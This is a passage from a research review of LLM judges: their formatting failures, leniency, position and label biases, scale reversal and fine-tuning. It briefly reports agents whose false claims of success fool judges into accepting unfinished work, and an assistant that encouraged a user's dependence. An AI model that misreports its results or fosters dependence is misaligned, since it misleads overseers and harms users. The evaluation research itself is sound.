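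### Agreement without sensitivity

A judge can agree well with people across a whole dataset and still overlook obvious damage to a text. Zhang and colleagues tested this by spoiling conversations in known ways and counting how often a judge's score fell by more than a set amount. The results for three judges, in percent of cases, were:

| Change to the conversation | ChatGPT (closed) | PaLM 2 (closed) | LLaMA-2-Chat 13B (open) |
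|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Utterances in shuffled order | 53.5 | 44.0 | 15.5 |
| Utterance replaced | 73.0 | 49.0 | 7.5 |
| Utterance repeated | 9.5 | 23.0 | 66.5 |
| Speaker contradicts himself or herself | 7.5 | 36.5 | 53.5 |
| Content removed | 4.0 | 35.5 | 23.0 |
| Average of all eight tests | 22.2 | 34.9 | 38.6 |

ChatGPT had the highest correlation with the reference ratings for conversations (0.644) and LLaMA-2-Chat the lowest of these three (0.522), but their order is reversed here. ChatGPT noticed coherence problems and missed most of the others. The comparison isn't exact, because the open judge's score was a probability and the closed judges' scores were ratings, so a fixed drop may be easier to reach on one scale than on the other. The contrasts within each column don't depend on this difference in scale, and they suggest that ordinary conversations seldom contain these faults, so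 a judge can miss them without losing much agreement.

Thakur and colleagues had judges grade "Yes" or "Sure" as the answer to every trivia question, which was always wrong. Llama 2 70B marked many of these answers correct, although it agreed fairly well with human ratings on real answers. Some judges also rejected answers that repeated a reference answer word for word.

A judge's overall score for a model can also be wrong. Some judges that agreed with people on more than 90% of the answers still put a model's score more than 10 points away from the human one, because their errors ran mostly in one direction. Even the three best judges were off by up to 5 points. Ranking the models was much easier. A program that passed any response containing a reference answer had a Scott's pi of only 0.64, and Mistral 7B had 0.66, but both ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did, with rank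 correlations of 0.99 and 0.98. They matched GPT-4 Turbo at ranking because their errors affected all nine models in much the same way. But the nine ranged from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to GPT-4 Turbo, and most judges had trouble ordering the weaker ones, so a cheap judge that correctly ranks models this far apart may not correctly rank two versions of the same model.

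## Experiments on why open judges fail

An agreement score shows that a judge went wrong but not how. The judge may have broken the output format, misread the scale, passed too many bad responses or reacted to something irrelevant. Researchers have tested most of these explanations separately, often by changing only one part of the prompt. Closed judges share most of these faults, which limits how much of the gap between open and closed judges they can explain.

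### Unreadable verdicts

Song, Su and colleagues (2024), in *FineSurE*, measured bad formatting and bad judgement separately. Ten models checked summaries of news articles. For each sentence, the judge had to name a type of factual error, or report no error, and give a reason. The output had to be in JSON, a text format with named fields that a program can read. The researchers counted the usable outputs, then measured accuracy on those outputs only:

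| Judge | Access | Usable outputs | Balanced accuracy on usable outputs |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 70B | open | 98.3% | 92.0% |
| GPT-4o | closed | 98.1% | 91.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | open | 97.8% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 1 Pro | closed | 98.0% | 87.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | closed | 98.1% | 86.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | closed | 93.1% | 78.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, instruction-tuned | open | 88.9% | 78.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | open | 86.2% | 56.5% |
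| Mixtral 8x7B, untuned | open | 63.1% | 50.7% |
| Phi-2 | open | 50.4% | 48.1% |

The unusable outputs included broken JSON, stray Python code, and lists that covered only some of the sentences.

A short calculation shows how much such failures can cost. Suppose that 47% of a judge's outputs parse, 80% of those are right, and a coin toss settles the rest. Its accuracy is

0.47 × 0.80 + 0.53 × 0.50 ≈ 0.64.

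With perfect formatting, the judge's score would be 80%, provided the unreadable cases were no harder than the others. The 16-point loss is the unreadable share (0.53) times the judge's margin over chance (0.30), so a judge with almost no margin loses little from bad formatting. By this formula, bad formatting lowered Llama 2's score by about 1 point, but the model trailed GPT-4o by 35 points on readable outputs, so its main problem was bad judgement. Bad formatting lowered the tuned Mixtral's score by about 3 points, and it trailed GPT-4o by 13 points on readable outputs.

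The two Mixtral rows isolate the effect of instruction tuning, since both versions have the same size and architecture. Tuning raised the usable share by 26 points and accuracy by 28.

Closed models had formatting trouble too. In a second task, judges matched the sentences of a summary to a list of key facts. Only 74.5% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's outputs were usable, compared with 87.5% for the tuned Mixtral and 99.8% for Gemma 2.

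Large open models now usually format their verdicts correctly. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) reports almost no parse failures for a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in most settings, but many when the model was told to reason step by step in Greek. Some judges in the same tests returned valid but empty JSON, which a simple parse check would miss.

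### What constrained decoding can repair

A model writes one token at a time, and for each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Constrained decoding adds a program that holds a schema, a formal description of the permitted output. Suppose the schema allows only these two outputs:

```
{"verdict": "PASS"}
{"verdict": "FAIL"}
```

Once the model has written the opening of the object, the program blocks every token that could not continue into `PASS` or `FAIL`. The result will parse unless the output hits its length limit first. However, a judge that favours passing a bad response will now produce a valid but wrong `PASS`. In the worked example, constrained decoding could recover the 16 points lost to formatting, but not the 20 points lost to wrong verdicts.

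Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested constrained decoding on five open models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The 14 tasks involved extracting data and filling in forms, not judging. Without constraints, between 78.6% and 100% of the outputs matched the schema; with constraints, all of them did. Constraints also corrected many wrong values, because a model that had written a price as text now had to write a number. Llama 3.2 1B's content score rose from 77.1% to 98.6%. Errors of understanding remained, however. When a task required a web search and an email, the smallest Qwen model requested only the search, with or without constraints, and this output still matched the schema.

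Enforcing an output format can also reduce accuracy. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), enforcing a schema lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Asking for JSON in the prompt without enforcing it changed the accuracy of the three models tested by between −5.7 and +3.4 points. An evaluator who adds a schema to help a small judge should therefore compare its accuracy with and without the constraint.

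Closed services don't guarantee valid output either. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) compares three closed models with and without the provider's schema enforcement. With enforcement, the share of valid JSON rose from 86.0% to 95.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash but fell from 86.9% to 80.8% for GPT-5.4. The share of correct values changed by at most about 3 percentage points.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, traced one such failure to a fault in Google's batch service rather than in the model. In October 2026, they ran a panel of five closed judges through the providers' batch services, which process large numbers of requests together. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite failed a format check, and so did its replacement, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Han and Kim then tested Google's service with prompts that deliberately contradicted the required output schema. With the setting they had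 been using, all 20 outputs followed the schema when they sent the requests individually, but none of the 20 batch outputs did. With a different setting, all 20 followed it in both modes. Once they switched to that setting, only 27 of the panel's 129,770 outputs were still unreadable after a retry.

The same checks turned up an error that a schema can't fix. One criterion passes a response only if it does not ask the user for more information, and the test response consisted entirely of follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 returned valid JSON and correctly explained that the response failed the criterion, but it set `criteria_met` to `true`.

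### Seven open judges of psychological safety

In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) found both kinds of failure in one screening of open models. The judges scored 3,000 messages that three closed models wrote in conversations about mental health, companionship and coaching. They rated each message from 0 to 5 on six qualities, including empathy, crisis handling and the safety of any advice, and flagged whether the user was in crisis. Every judge received the same prompt and had to reason before giving its scores in JSON.

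The researchers first ran three closed judges: GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then gave the same task to seven open models and counted how many failures each caught. A message counted as a failure if the closed judges' average score for it on a safety-critical quality was below a set threshold.

| Open judge | Messages with readable scores | Failures caught |
|---|---:|---:|
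| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | – |
| Mistral NeMo | 47% | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56% | – |
| Qwen3-8B | clean output | 0% |
| Phi-4 | clean output | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | clean output | 2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | clean output | 31% |

Six of the seven open judges failed. Three could not keep to the format, and the other three kept to it but gave nearly everything a 4 or 5. Qwen3-14B marked 0.5% of the 3,000 messages as failures, whereas 14.9% were failures by the closed judges' average. In one conversation, the assistant encouraged the user to depend on it by telling them to come and talk whenever they liked. The closed judges gave this 0 or 1 for respecting boundaries, and Qwen3-14B gave it 5.

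Gemma 4 26B was the exception. It produced clean output, used the low end of the scale and had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the closed judges' average on the subset that a psychologist had also rated. It uses only about 4 billion of its parameters for each token, so it succeeded without heavy computation.

These results measure agreement with closed judges, not with people. Keeman and Keeman themselves argue that the closed judges' average is unsafe for this task, so an open judge could lose points for disagreeing with that average when the average is wrong. This can't account for a judge that finds almost no failures, but it makes Gemma's 31% hard to interpret.

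### Disposition or capability

Keeman and Keeman conclude that most open judges can grade critically but are not disposed to. In their account, developers of closed models deliberately train them to grade, which teaches the models to use the whole scale and follow the rubric. Ordinary chat training rewards helpfulness and agreeableness, so a model with only this training gives high scores to nearly everything.

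They add that a modest bias can have drastic effects when failure depends on a threshold. Suppose scores below 2.5 count as failures and four bad messages deserve 1, 1.5, 2 and 2. A judge that adds half a point to every score still flags two of them. A judge that adds a point and a half flags none, although it ranks the messages in the same order.

Qwen3-14B's overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.01 with the closed judges' average. A fixed bonus added to every score would not explain this, because it would have left the order intact. The low correlation does not prove that Qwen couldn't tell good messages from bad, since squeezing all the scores into the top of the scale also destroys much of the order. But a lack of ability would explain the result equally well.

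The two Qwen models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, behaved almost identically, which Keeman and Keeman take as evidence that size is not the cause. But both models are small for a judge, and the largest open model in the screen was Gemma, with 26 billion parameters, so the screen can't show how a large open judge would behave.

The closed judges don't fully fit the account either. If closed training reliably produced critical graders, Gemini should not have been as lenient as it was. On messages involving a crisis, Claude marked 30.8% of the responses as failures, GPT-5.4 mini 26.7% and Gemini only 9.7%. Gemini also scored its own developer's responses 0.99 points higher than the other two judges did. It scored crisis handling 1.89 points higher than the psychologist did, though the psychologist had rated only about 11 crisis messages.

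Nobody outside the companies that trained the closed models can check the proposed cause, and Keeman and Keeman did not observe how any of those models was trained. The human evidence is also limited. One psychologist, who helped design the rubric, rated 173 messages that all three closed judges had scored.

Peng and colleagues' stricter prompt made two open judges clearly more accurate on coding sessions, but made a third worse. A few lines of instruction can't add much ability, so the two that improved had probably been applying too low a standard. This gives some support to the disposition account.

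### What the fine-tune adds

If the problem is disposition, training should be able to fix it. Keeman and Keeman trained Gemma 4 26B on about 2,800 graded examples to produce an open judge called aipsy-judge-1.0. The target scores were weighted averages of the three closed judges' scores, and they used the psychologist's ratings to choose the weights. For example, the empathy target gave Claude's score a weight of 60%, GPT-5.4 mini's 25% and Gemini's 15%.

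The first version caught more failures but left out the crisis flag on nearly every message, apparently because it closed the JSON after the six scores. Moving the flag away from the end fixed this. The second version marked down too many messages for advice and boundaries. The researchers had tripled the number of failures in the training data, and 92% of those failures involved advice or boundaries. For the final version, they repeated only the rarer kinds of failure.

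The table compares the original and final models' scores with the target scores. ICC, the intraclass correlation, is 1 when two sets of scores match exactly. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls if one judge consistently gives higher scores than the other.

| Measure | Original Gemma | aipsy-judge-1.0 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Failures caught | 22% | 49% | +27 points |
| Empathy, ICC | 0.50 | 0.71 | +0.21 |
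| Crisis flag, kappa | 0.65 | 0.82 | +0.17 |
| Overall score, ICC | 0.64 | 0.75 | +0.11 |
| Crisis handling, ICC | 0.74 | 0.79 | +0.05 |
| Advice safety, ICC | 0.36 | 0.33 | −0.03 |
| Boundary safety, ICC | 0.78 | 0.735 | −0.045 |

The gains are substantial, but the figures cover all 3,000 messages, including those used in training. Some of the improvement may not carry over to new conversations.

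The experiment is also a weak test of disposition, because Gemma was the only open model that had not failed the screen. Training Qwen3-14B in the same way would have been more informative. Even if that training had worked, there would be some doubt about why, because graded examples teach a model what counts as a failure and also make it more willing to give low scores.

When the researchers compressed the trained model's weights to about 4 bits each, roughly 16% of its outputs broke off in the middle of the JSON. At 8 bits, 99.7% were clean. People often compress open models to run them on cheap hardware, so some of the formatting errors blamed on a model may come from compression.

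### Leniency in other tests

Open judges also missed many violations in *IF-RewardBench*. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) reports the same leniency in open models that rated how relevant passages were to a search. The models overrated passages less when they only had to choose between relevant and not relevant, so part of the leniency may depend on the rating scale.

Closed judges are often lenient as well. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), five judges scored assessments of business risk an average of 0.46 points higher than 26 payment experts did. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 rated their own work more than a point higher than the experts did. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), four of five judges, including Gemini and Grok 4.3, were more lenient than human specialists, with GPT-5.4 the exception.

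*OSReward* (2026) offers an explanation for one kind of task, judging whether an AI agent has completed a job on a computer. Every judge's most common error was accepting unfinished work, and wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one. The judges relied more on the agent's own account than on the screenshots, so they tended to miss failed runs that ended with a claim of success.

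### Reversing the scale

A judge can only apply a rubric properly if it treats the numbers as labels for the descriptions beside them. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested whether judges do this by reversing the scale. In the normal prompt, 5 means excellent and 1 means very poor. The reversed prompt swaps these meanings but keeps the same criteria. Subtracting a reversed score from 6 converts it to the normal scale, where it should match the judge's score from the normal prompt.

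Some mismatches would occur anyway, because judges don't always repeat their own scores. The researchers therefore ran the normal prompt twice and calculated

deficit = agreement between the two normal runs − agreement between a normal and a reversed run.

On a set of news summaries, Gemma 4 31B repeated 97.7% of its scores under the normal prompt but matched only 80.8% after the reversal, a deficit of 16.9 points. GPT-5.4 matched a similar share after the reversal, 81.9%, but it had repeated only 86.2% under the normal prompt, so its deficit was about 4 points.

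The table gives the deficits in percentage points on five datasets. MT-Bench used a ten-point scale, which leaves more room for mismatches, so the columns aren't comparable.

| Judge | Access | SummEval | BiGGen-Bench | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 4 31B | open | 16.9 | 12.3 | 33.3 | 14.0 | 22.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | open | 7.7 | 4.4 | 12.4 | 2.2 | 8.2 |
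| Qwen3.5-122B | open | 4.9 | 6.4 | 15.0 | 1.1 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | open | 2.7 | 5.3 | 12.0 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | closed | 24.9 | 24.2 | 27.2 | 16.1 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | closed | 4.2 | 0.8 | 6.7 | 1.7 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | closed | 4.2 | 4.2 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 1.7 |

The worst judge was a closed model on three datasets and an open model on the other two. The larger Qwen model had a bigger deficit than the smaller one on four of the five, so greater size did not prevent the problem. The closed judges' figures have wider margins of error, so their exact order means little.

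This fault probably does not explain much of the accuracy gap. On RewardBench with the normal scale, Gemma 4 31B was 82.8% accurate and Qwen3.5-27B 82.5%, although Gemma's deficit was five times as large. A judge that relies on the usual meaning of the numbers may still grade well as long as that meaning stays the same. The risk is with unusual rubrics, such as those in which a higher number means a worse response.

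Kim and colleagues also averaged each judge's normal and reversed scores, which raised accuracy over a single normal run in 17 of 21 cases. However, most of the benefit may come from having two scores, because averaging one run in each direction had no consistent advantage over averaging two runs in the same direction.

Closed judges also ignore the wording of a rubric. The rubric Keeman and Keeman used caps empathy scores at 3 for messages that express warmth without substance, yet all three closed judges gave such messages 4 or 5.

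### Irrelevant labels

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, February 2026) added false labels to pairs of texts. For example, one text might be labeled as written by an educated author and the other as written by an uneducated one. The judge compared each pair twice, with the labels swapped the second time. Since the texts and their order stayed the same, the labels should not have affected its choice.

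The table shows the results for 100 pairs of short stories. A figure of 16 means the judge chose the first story 16 percentage points more often when that story had the favoured label than when it had the other label.

| Judge | Access | New over old | Educated over uneducated | Human over AI |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | closed | 16 | 8 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | closed | 9 | 19 | 7 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | closed | 71 | 65 | 25 |
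| Llama 3 70B | open | 14 | 46 | 11 |
| Gemma 3 27B | open | 31 | 35 | 45 |
| Qwen3-235B | open | 29 | 74 | 25 |

The two steadiest judges overall were closed models, but the dates affected Claude 3 Haiku, also a closed model, more than twice as strongly as any other judge. Labels for the author's gender and ethnicity had little consistent effect. Each test used only 100 pairs, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

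The judges also had to explain their choices. In a parallel test with answers to factual questions, Qwen3-235B mentioned the education labels in 76% of its explanations and Gemma 3 in 58%. The three closed judges did so in less than 4%. Mentioning the labels did not make Qwen and Gemma less biased, but someone reading their explanations would have had a better chance of noticing the bias.

### Position

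Position bias varies as much among open judges, and among closed ones, as it does between the two groups. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures how far each of 21 judges is from choosing the first response half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.2 percentage points and Qwen3-8B by 19.2. Small and cheap models were generally the most biased.

In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured whichever summary came second, GPT-4o mini did so moderately, and the open DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed almost no preference for either position. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports no position bias in any of the language models from 2026 that it tested as judges.

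A judge that favors neither position on average can still change its verdicts when the order changes, because errors favoring the first position cancel out errors favoring the second. Feng and colleagues found contradictions on 76% of sampled pairs for Llama 3 8B, 44% for Qwen3-4B and 25% for the closed Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Large open models also differ widely. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), when ties were not allowed, swapping the order reversed the result on 24% of pairs for gpt-oss-120b and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

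### Size, context and copied training data

The best evidence that small size lowers accuracy is still Liu and colleagues' comparison of the three Llama 3.1 models. Among closed judges, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini had the worst results on position, labels and reversed scales. All three are from their developers' cheaper ranges and may also be small, but their developers have not published their sizes. Gemini 2.0 Flash, another cheaper model, was among the most consistent in the label test, so a cheap judge is not necessarily unreliable.

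There is much less evidence that short context makes open judges fail. A model's context is the amount of text it can take in at once, and anything beyond the limit gets cut off. Song and colleagues noted that GPT-4 models could handle 128,000 tokens in 2024, while open models generally stopped at about 8,000. They suggested that cut-off prompts might cause failures but did not test this by varying the length. Llama 3 70B matched GPT-4o on their news summaries despite having the 8,000-token limit, so the limit did no visible harm there.

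A model's context limit could still matter with long prompts. The instructions in Keeman and Keeman's screen take up about 5,000 tokens, which leaves Gemma 2 9B little room for the conversation within its 8,000-token limit. But Llama 3.1 8B has a limit of 128,000 tokens and produced even fewer readable scores. Recent open judges can also process the much longer coding sessions in Peng and colleagues' test.

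Another possible explanation is that open models judge badly because their developers trained them on text copied from closed models. Such a model might learn the style of a good answer without learning to recognise one. Zhang and colleagues' dialogue study showed that instruction data matters, since models with the same base differed widely as judges, but it did not isolate the effect of the data's source. A proper test, which none of the experiments described here ran, would train two copies of one base model on equal amounts of data, one set written by people and the other by a closed model, and then compare the copies as judges.

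The nearest evidence is about models trained to copy closed judges' scores. In one conversation, a user was in immediate danger of self-harm, and the assistant replied warmly without getting help. The psychologist gave the reply 0 for empathy, while the strictest of the three closed judges gave it 4. No weighted average of the judges' scores can be lower than 4, so a model trained on such averages can't learn the psychologist's score from them. This shows how an open judge can learn a closed judge's mistake, but not why it would be worse than the closed judge it learned from.

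### Which explanations hold up

| Proposed cause | In open judges | In closed judges |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable output | shown, mainly in small or older models | also occurs, sometimes through the service |
| Misapplied scale or rubric | shown, with no clear link to accuracy on normal scales | also occurs |
| Leniency | shown | also occurs, varying by model |
| Position and irrelevant labels | shown | also occurs |
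| Small size | shown for accuracy | plausible, but sizes are unpublished |
| Short context | plausible for older models | not tested |
| Training text copied from closed models | plausible | not tested |

One plausible explanation is that chat training makes open judges lenient. Their leniency is well documented, but the link to chat training is not. The screening test that prompted the idea can't distinguish a judge that avoids giving low scores from one that fails to detect which answers deserve them.

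## Training open models to judge

In 2023, researchers began training open models specifically to grade, partly to stop depending on GPT-4. The early fine-tuned judges mostly learned by copying verdicts from OpenAI's models. They came close to GPT-4 on test data that resembled their training data, but usually fell behind on other data. Since 2025, several groups have instead rewarded judges for verdicts that a program can check. Some of these open judges match closed models on particular tests.

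### Making a fine-tuned judge

JudgeLM, which Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023), in *JudgeLM*, built from the open chatbot Vicuna, shows the usual procedure:

1. Collect instructions. The researchers sampled 105,000 from four public collections.
2. Collect responses. Eleven open models answered the instructions, and the researchers drew two answers at random for each.
3. Obtain verdicts. GPT-4 scored both answers and explained the scores, once with a reference answer in the prompt and once without. The verdicts cost about $4,000.
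4. Train the model. It reads an instruction and two answers, and training makes it more likely to write GPT-4's scores and explanation.

The researchers kept 5,000 of the examples for testing and checked their labels by hand. Before training, the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna failed to produce a pair of scores for 77% of these test items. JudgeLM produced scores for all of them.

| Judge | Access | Agreement with test labels | Same verdict in both orders |
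|---|---|---:|---:|
| JudgeLM 33B | open | 89.0% | 91.4% |
| JudgeLM 13B | open | 84.3% | 85.0% |
| JudgeLM 7B | open | 81.1% | 83.6% |
| Auto-J 13B | open | 74.9% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | closed | 73.8% | 68.9% |

Zhu and colleagues point out that JudgeLM's agreement with its teacher, GPT-4, is higher than the 82% maximum agreement between people on MT-Bench. The two figures measure agreement with different judges on different data, so they don't show that JudgeLM is better than a human judge.

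The size of the starting model mattered more than the amount of training data. The 33-billion-parameter model reached 85.4% agreement with 3,500 training examples, while the 7-billion-parameter model reached 83.7% with 100,000 examples.

JudgeLM writes its scores before its explanation, so a user who needs only the scores can stop it early. On eight graphics cards, the 7B version judged 5,000 pairs in 3 minutes without explanations and in 50 minutes with them. This order means the explanation can't improve the scores, but putting the explanation first hardly changed the model's agreement with GPT-4.

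### Swapping the order in training

To reduce position bias, the researchers added copies of training examples with the two answers swapped. They also swapped the scores and the references to "Answer 1" and "Answer 2", so that the same text won in both versions. Favouring a position therefore doesn't help the judge pick the winner across the two versions.

They tested this on a 7B judge with 3,500 training examples. Trained without the swapped copies, the judge gave the same verdict in both orders on 73.5% of pairs and favoured whichever answer came first on 19.8%. Adding the copies raised the first figure to 78.9% and lowered the second to 15.3%. Agreement with the test labels rose by less than a point, so most of the benefit was in consistency.

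The judge's performance also depended on the form of its prompt. After training without reference answers, it did worse when the test prompt included one, although the reference should have made the task easier. Its agreement fell from 75.9% to 73.1%, and it favoured the first answer on 29.4% of pairs. Training on both kinds of prompt solved this problem.

### Merging two judges in Prometheus 2

JudgeLM was trained mainly on pairs of responses. In *Prometheus 2*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) wanted a judge that could also score single responses against a user's rubric. They started from two of Mistral's open models, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B.

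Their pointwise data came from the first Prometheus, a judge built on Llama 2. The data contains 1,000 sets of grading criteria and 20,000 instructions, each with five responses, one for each score from 1 to 5. The researchers also paired the five responses to each instruction in all ten possible ways, which produced 200,000 pairwise examples. The existing scores determined the better response in each pair, and GPT-4 wrote a new explanation comparing the two.

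The researchers trained one copy of the starting model on the pointwise data and another on the pairwise data. They then combined the two sets of weights. In the simplest version, each weight in the final model is a weighted average:

θ_final = α × θ_d + (1 − α) × θ_p

Here θ_d is the pointwise judge's weight, θ_p is the pairwise judge's, and α sets the balance. With α at 0.5, weights of 0.20 and 0.40 become 0.30. Averaging makes sense because both judges started from the same model, so corresponding weights still have similar functions. The released judges use a variant called DARE-Linear, which randomly drops some of the weight changes from training and scales up the rest before averaging.

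The table compares merging with other kinds of training. Pointwise results are correlations with GPT-4's scores, averaged over three test sets, and pairwise results are accuracy against human choices, averaged over three others.

| Training | Mistral 7B, pointwise | Mistral 7B, pairwise | Mixtral, pointwise | Mixtral, pairwise |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.417 | 64.1% | 0.541 | 74.6% |
| Pointwise only | 0.539 | 64.8% | 0.625 | 64.4% |
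| Pairwise only | – | 72.6% | – | 75.4% |
| Both datasets together | 0.485 | 73.1% | 0.595 | 75.3% |
| Separately, then merged | 0.624 | 73.5% | 0.670 | 79.2% |

(The researchers give two values for one of the scores behind the 0.624. The lower value would make the average 0.610.)

Merging a pointwise judge with a pairwise judge gave the best result in every column. Merging two judges trained on the same format with different random seeds did slightly worse than using one, so the benefit came from combining the two formats, not just from averaging two models. Pointwise training alone lowered Mixtral's pairwise accuracy by ten points, which shows that training on one format can hurt performance on another.

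Prometheus 2's gains over Mixtral, its starting model, varied widely between tests. On FLASK, the correlation with human scores rose from 0.420 to 0.555, compared with 0.679 for GPT-4. On human-labelled MT-Bench pairs without ties, accuracy rose by only half a point, to 72.0%, while GPT-4 scored 79.9%. Prometheus 2 beat GPT-4 by 90.7% to 85.5% on a test built in the same way as its training data. On the human-labelled test set of another judge, Auto-J, Prometheus 2 scored 58.4% and GPT-4 52.8% with ties included. Without ties, Prometheus 2 scored 80.0% and GPT-4 83.1%.

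Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that the judge can only score a response from 1 to 5 or choose between two responses. It isn't reliable for a ten-point scale or a checklist.

### Testing judges on each other's data

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) examined this problem in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* by testing four fine-tuned judges on one another's test sets. Besides JudgeLM and the first Prometheus, they tested PandaLM, which was trained on GPT-3.5's verdicts, and Auto-J, which was trained on human preferences. The first three columns show the share of pairs judged correctly, and the last shows the correlation with GPT-4's scores for single responses.

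| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| JudgeLM 7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM 7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J 13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.61 |
| Prometheus 13B | 54.2% | 45.3% | 47.8% | 0.86 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% | 64.4% | 42.7% | 0.64 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.74 |

The trained judges' performance fell most when the format changed. Prometheus was trained to score single responses, and on its own test it beat GPT-4. To get the pairwise results above, the researchers had it score each response separately and compared the scores. When they asked it to choose between two responses directly, its accuracy was between 16% and 29%. JudgeLM and PandaLM, which were trained only to compare pairs, did badly at scoring single responses.

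Auto-J, which was trained on both formats, did better. It beat GPT-3.5 on all three pairwise tests and PandaLM on PandaLM's own test. The results are therefore strong evidence against narrow training, but weaker evidence against fine-tuned judges in general.

All four models judged multi-turn conversations poorly because they had trained on single exchanges. On MT-Bench, they scored between 48.7% and 55.2%, compared with 66.9% for GPT-4. They also did poorly on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, where the wrong response looks better. JudgeLM averaged 31% across the four subsets, Auto-J 28%, PandaLM 27% and Prometheus 25%, compared with 73% for GPT-4.

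Huang and colleagues conclude from the LLMBar scores that fine-tuned judges favour superficial quality, but they did not test the models those judges were trained from. The bias may have existed before the training, since the untuned LLaMA-2-70B-Chat scored only 33% on the same pairs in 2023. Prometheus 2 did much worse on these pairs than its starting model, while OffsetBias, which was trained to resist grading biases, did much better than its own. Training can evidently increase or reduce this bias, depending on the data.

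### Loss of general instruction following

The same study argues that fine-tuned judges lose their general ability to follow instructions. The researchers changed the grading prompts and looked at how the judges responded. They did not measure this ability with a separate benchmark.

When prompted to reason before giving a verdict, JudgeLM and PandaLM did not do so and wrote their verdicts in the usual format. The same prompt raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on PandaLM's test from 64.4% to 70.0%.

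Prompts that asked about a specific quality gave mixed results. When the researchers rewrote the prompts to ask about factual errors or toxicity, Auto-J and Prometheus did no better than with their original prompts. But on pairs that tested safety, a rewritten prompt raised Auto-J's accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%, so the model had clearly kept some ability to use new instructions.

Adding worked examples lowered JudgeLM's accuracy on PandaLM's test from 68.2% to 41.1%. But it also lowered GPT-4's accuracy there, from 75.8% to 64.9%, so the examples themselves may be part of the problem. Together, the tests show that some fine-tuned judges became rigid, but they don't show how much general ability those judges lost.

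Huang and colleagues describe such judges as task-specific classifiers. To test this, they trained DeBERTa, a model about 20 times smaller than the 7B Vicuna, to output a verdict without writing any text. It scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test, against 82.4% for a Vicuna trained on the same data, so the larger model's ability to write and reason added almost nothing on this kind of test. The two models also agreed with each other much more than with GPT-4.

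The researchers still saw a use for fine-tuned judges in CascadedEval, a method that measures the judge's confidence in each judgment and sends the less confident half of the items to GPT-4. With JudgeLM as the judge, this raised average accuracy on four test sets from 69.7% to 77.5%, close to the 78.9% of GPT-4 alone, with half as many GPT-4 calls.

### How far a copy can exceed its teacher

When a judge learns from GPT-4's verdicts, training rewards it for matching GPT-4 even where GPT-4 is wrong. Suppose GPT-4 picks the right response in 85 of 100 pairs. Five of its 15 errors are random, and the other ten come from a preference for longer responses. The random errors have no pattern for the judge to learn, so with enough examples it could get 90 pairs right. It would still learn the preference for longer responses, and more examples of the same kind would reinforce it.

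Zhu and colleagues defend copying on similar grounds, noting that student models sometimes outperform their teachers. JudgeLM-33B gave the same verdict in both orders on 91.4% of pairs, versus 85.8% for GPT-4. Its higher consistency is plausible because training on swapped examples taught it to ignore position.

The evidence on accuracy is less secure. On PandaLM's human-labelled test, JudgeLM-33B, which was trained on GPT-4's judgments, scored 75.2% and GPT-4 scored 66.5%, but the GPT-4 figure came from PandaLM's developers. When Huang and colleagues ran the newer November 2023 version of GPT-4 on this test with a different prompt, it scored 75.8%, slightly above JudgeLM-33B.

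### Rewarding correct verdicts

Reinforcement learning can train a judge without copying a teacher's verdicts, provided there is another way to know which response is better. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) created 22,000 pairs of responses in which the better one was known. For 17,000 of them, a model altered a real user's instruction and answered the altered version, and that answer became the worse response to the original instruction. Zeng and colleagues had built parts of LLMBar in much the same way. The other 5,000 pairs came from mathematics problems, where the worse response had the wrong final answer.

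The judge writes out its reasoning and then chooses a response. A program gives it a reward of 1 if the choice is correct and 0 otherwise. No one supplies the reasoning, so the judge can develop whatever reasoning leads to correct verdicts.

The training method, called GRPO, samples several outputs for the same pair and compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

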